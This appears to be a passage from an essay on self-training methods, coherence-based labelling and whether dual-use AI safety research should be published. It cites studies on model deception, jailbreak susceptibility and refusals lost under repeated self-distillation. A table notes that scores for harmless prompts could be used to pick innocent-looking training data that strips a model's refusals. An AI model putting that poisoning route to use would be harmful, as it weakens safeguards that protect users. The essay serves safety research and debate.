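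### Fixing failures without explaining them

Some of the strongest evidence that research can reduce these risks involves very little theory. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks. For each problem, the agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve scores on several public safety benchmarks at once without losing much general ability.

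The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, the agents' best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers. Giving the agents a human idea as a starting point didn't help.

This was possible because somebody had already turned each failure into a test. The agents didn't need to know why a model deceives people, only whether it did so less often after a change. For failures of this kind, a good measurement may be more useful than a good explanation. Likewise, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' most useful contribution to safety may be the discovery that developers should check refusals after every round of self-distillation, whatever the cause turns out to be.

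An explanation matters more when there is no test, as with the silently failing detectors that worry Canavan and colleagues. Automated researchers couldn't repair such a detector by improving its score, because they would have no trustworthy score. A theory that identifies the conditions under which coherent answers are likely to be false could then give a warning that no benchmark can. Coherence theory gives such a condition, but checking it requires knowing how briefly the model could describe the true answers, and a developer without labels doesn't know the true answers.

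Understanding the mechanism does help reduce the risk, but less, and less directly, than Qiu and colleagues suggest. Researchers have used theory to decide what to measure, but they still need to take the measurements.

### Whether the understanding comes in time

So far, researchers have identified problems with these methods months or years after the methods appeared. Askell and colleagues distilled a prompt into a model in 2021, but researchers found only five years later that repeating this step with a harmless hint can destroy a model's refusals. Wen and colleagues released ICM in June 2025, and at least seven months passed before Canavan and colleagues finished testing how label-free methods behave on less convenient data. A company could easily train and release a model in that time.

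The comparison is a little unfair, because few people had a reason to study recursive self-distillation before developers became interested in using it, and critics can't test a method until it exists. But the first serious attempt to break a method normally comes several months after the method appears, and companies are free to use it in the meantime.

Automation could shorten the delay. If agents can repair well-measured failures, as Chen and colleagues found, the slowest step may become noticing a new failure and building a test for it. But the same kind of agent could also search for training methods that raise capability, so faster research doesn't by itself put safety ahead of capability.

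Developers also have to want to use what researchers learn. Freezing the teacher in self-distillation or repeating a refusal test costs almost nothing compared with training a large model, and companies have good commercial reasons to avoid a chatbot that helps with crimes. Developers are less likely to follow advice that limits capability, such as stopping after 20 rounds when the model does better at round 40 on every benchmark that customers look at.

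People who agree on the technical results may still disagree on how to use them. The announcement of Trait Selection Decomposition says that the wider judgements about its role in reducing AI risk are those of the Apollo Research authors, and not necessarily those of their co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Researchers can use the same equations to try to remove bad traits or to try to make training more efficient.

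### The dispute over dual-use research

Safety researchers had debated this problem for years before anyone raised it about coherence. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that people who want to reduce catastrophic risk should avoid work that improves general capabilities as a side effect. A project should improve safety relative to capability, because a safer model that is also much more capable may leave the world no better off. Capability research already has plenty of money and talent, so safety researchers add little by contributing to it.

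Ren, Basart and colleagues turned this into a statistical test in *Safetywashing* (2024). They compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on general capability, and found that many of the safety scores rose with capability. Progress on such a benchmark may show only that models have become more capable. Scores on TruthfulQA, one of the datasets on which ICM did well, were closely correlated with general capability.

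By this standard, the case for counting feedback-free training as safety research is weak, because its main result is higher accuracy, which is a capability even if researchers call it truthfulness. The case is stronger for using coherence to detect deception, where a small model scores a large model's answers without making the large model more capable. Both methods use the same score, but measuring with it adds much less capability than training on it.

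Others think this research is worth its side effects. One reason is that safety and capability often can't be separated. People who want to supervise models on tasks beyond human ability need to get accurate answers without reliable labels, which is why many of them work on unsupervised methods. A researcher who avoided everything that might improve accuracy would have to give up on that problem. Another reason is that self-training saves money, so companies will use it whether or not safety researchers study it. Refusing to study it would then mainly leave its faults undiscovered.

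In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose speeding up technologies that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it, so that the protective technology comes first without stopping progress altogether. For self-training, this would mean building tests for lost refusals and wrong concepts before publishing ways to scale the methods up. Coherence research has tended to go in the opposite order, producing the method first, then the theory, and the tests for failure last or at about the same time as the theory.

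Hobbhahn and Chan considered a close parallel in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023). Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, and what they learn can suggest ways to improve those networks. Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that whether to publish depends on how much the work helps alignment compared with how easily someone could use it to increase capabilities. They recommended publishing low-risk work widely and showing work with high capability potential to a small group of trusted people first. Hobbhahn now runs Apollo Research, which published its framework for traits openly.

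### Publishing in full, in part or not at all

Their approach works better on parts of a paper than on the whole paper, because a single paper can both warn about a risk and explain how to create it. The table shows the approach applied to four results.

| Result | How it helps someone make a model safer | How it helps someone make a model more capable or harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions under which coherent answers are false | Shows when not to trust the labels | Shows which tasks to avoid, a small saving |
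| Advice on how many unlabelled questions to use | Warns against too many questions in a narrow subject | Suggests using far more than earlier work did |
| Any trainable model can serve as the prior | Allows training towards an aligned model's standards | Allows training towards a harmful model's standards |
| Scores for how harmless prompts affect refusals | Helps filter training data | Helps choose harmless-looking data that removes refusals |

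The conditions for failure are the easiest to recommend for publication. Everyone who uses these methods needs to know them, including small companies that would never be in a trusted group, and they offer little to an attacker. Publishing the scores for harmless prompts is a harder decision, because somebody could use them to prepare training data that looks innocent and pass it to a developer. But people who control an open model can already remove its refusals by simpler means, so the extra danger is mostly to companies that train on data from outsiders. Those companies would also benefit most from using the scores to filter their data.

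Withholding the coherence algorithm would have achieved very little, because it relies mainly on a standard method from the 1980s. A delay could plausibly have mattered only for the paper's advice on scale, but a company with enough computing power to follow that advice probably employs people who could have thought of it.

Withholding details also harms safety, because outsiders can't find errors in work they can't repeat. vigji could test the finding about reward-seeking on Olmo 3 as part of a training course, because that model's developers had released versions from several stages of training. Nobody outside OpenAI could run that test on o3. Zhong published every transcript from the 60 runs, so readers who doubt the account of a model's personality can check what the model wrote. METR had to redact its most informative evidence about Anthropic's research, so outsiders had to guess how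 close the company was to a dangerous threshold.

Partial publication works best when readers can check the claim without the withheld part. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cut passages from the harmful answers they print, which protects readers without weakening the argument. Researchers with a result about scaling could similarly publish the theory, the small experiments and the failures, and share large-scale training settings first with people who can test what the resulting models do.

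Withholding results is hardest to justify when they show how self-training fails. Seventeen of the 25 researchers Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed expected companies and governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced research abilities for their own use. If those organisations also kept what they knew about these failures to themselves, the people affected by their models could not tell whether anyone had looked for the problem.
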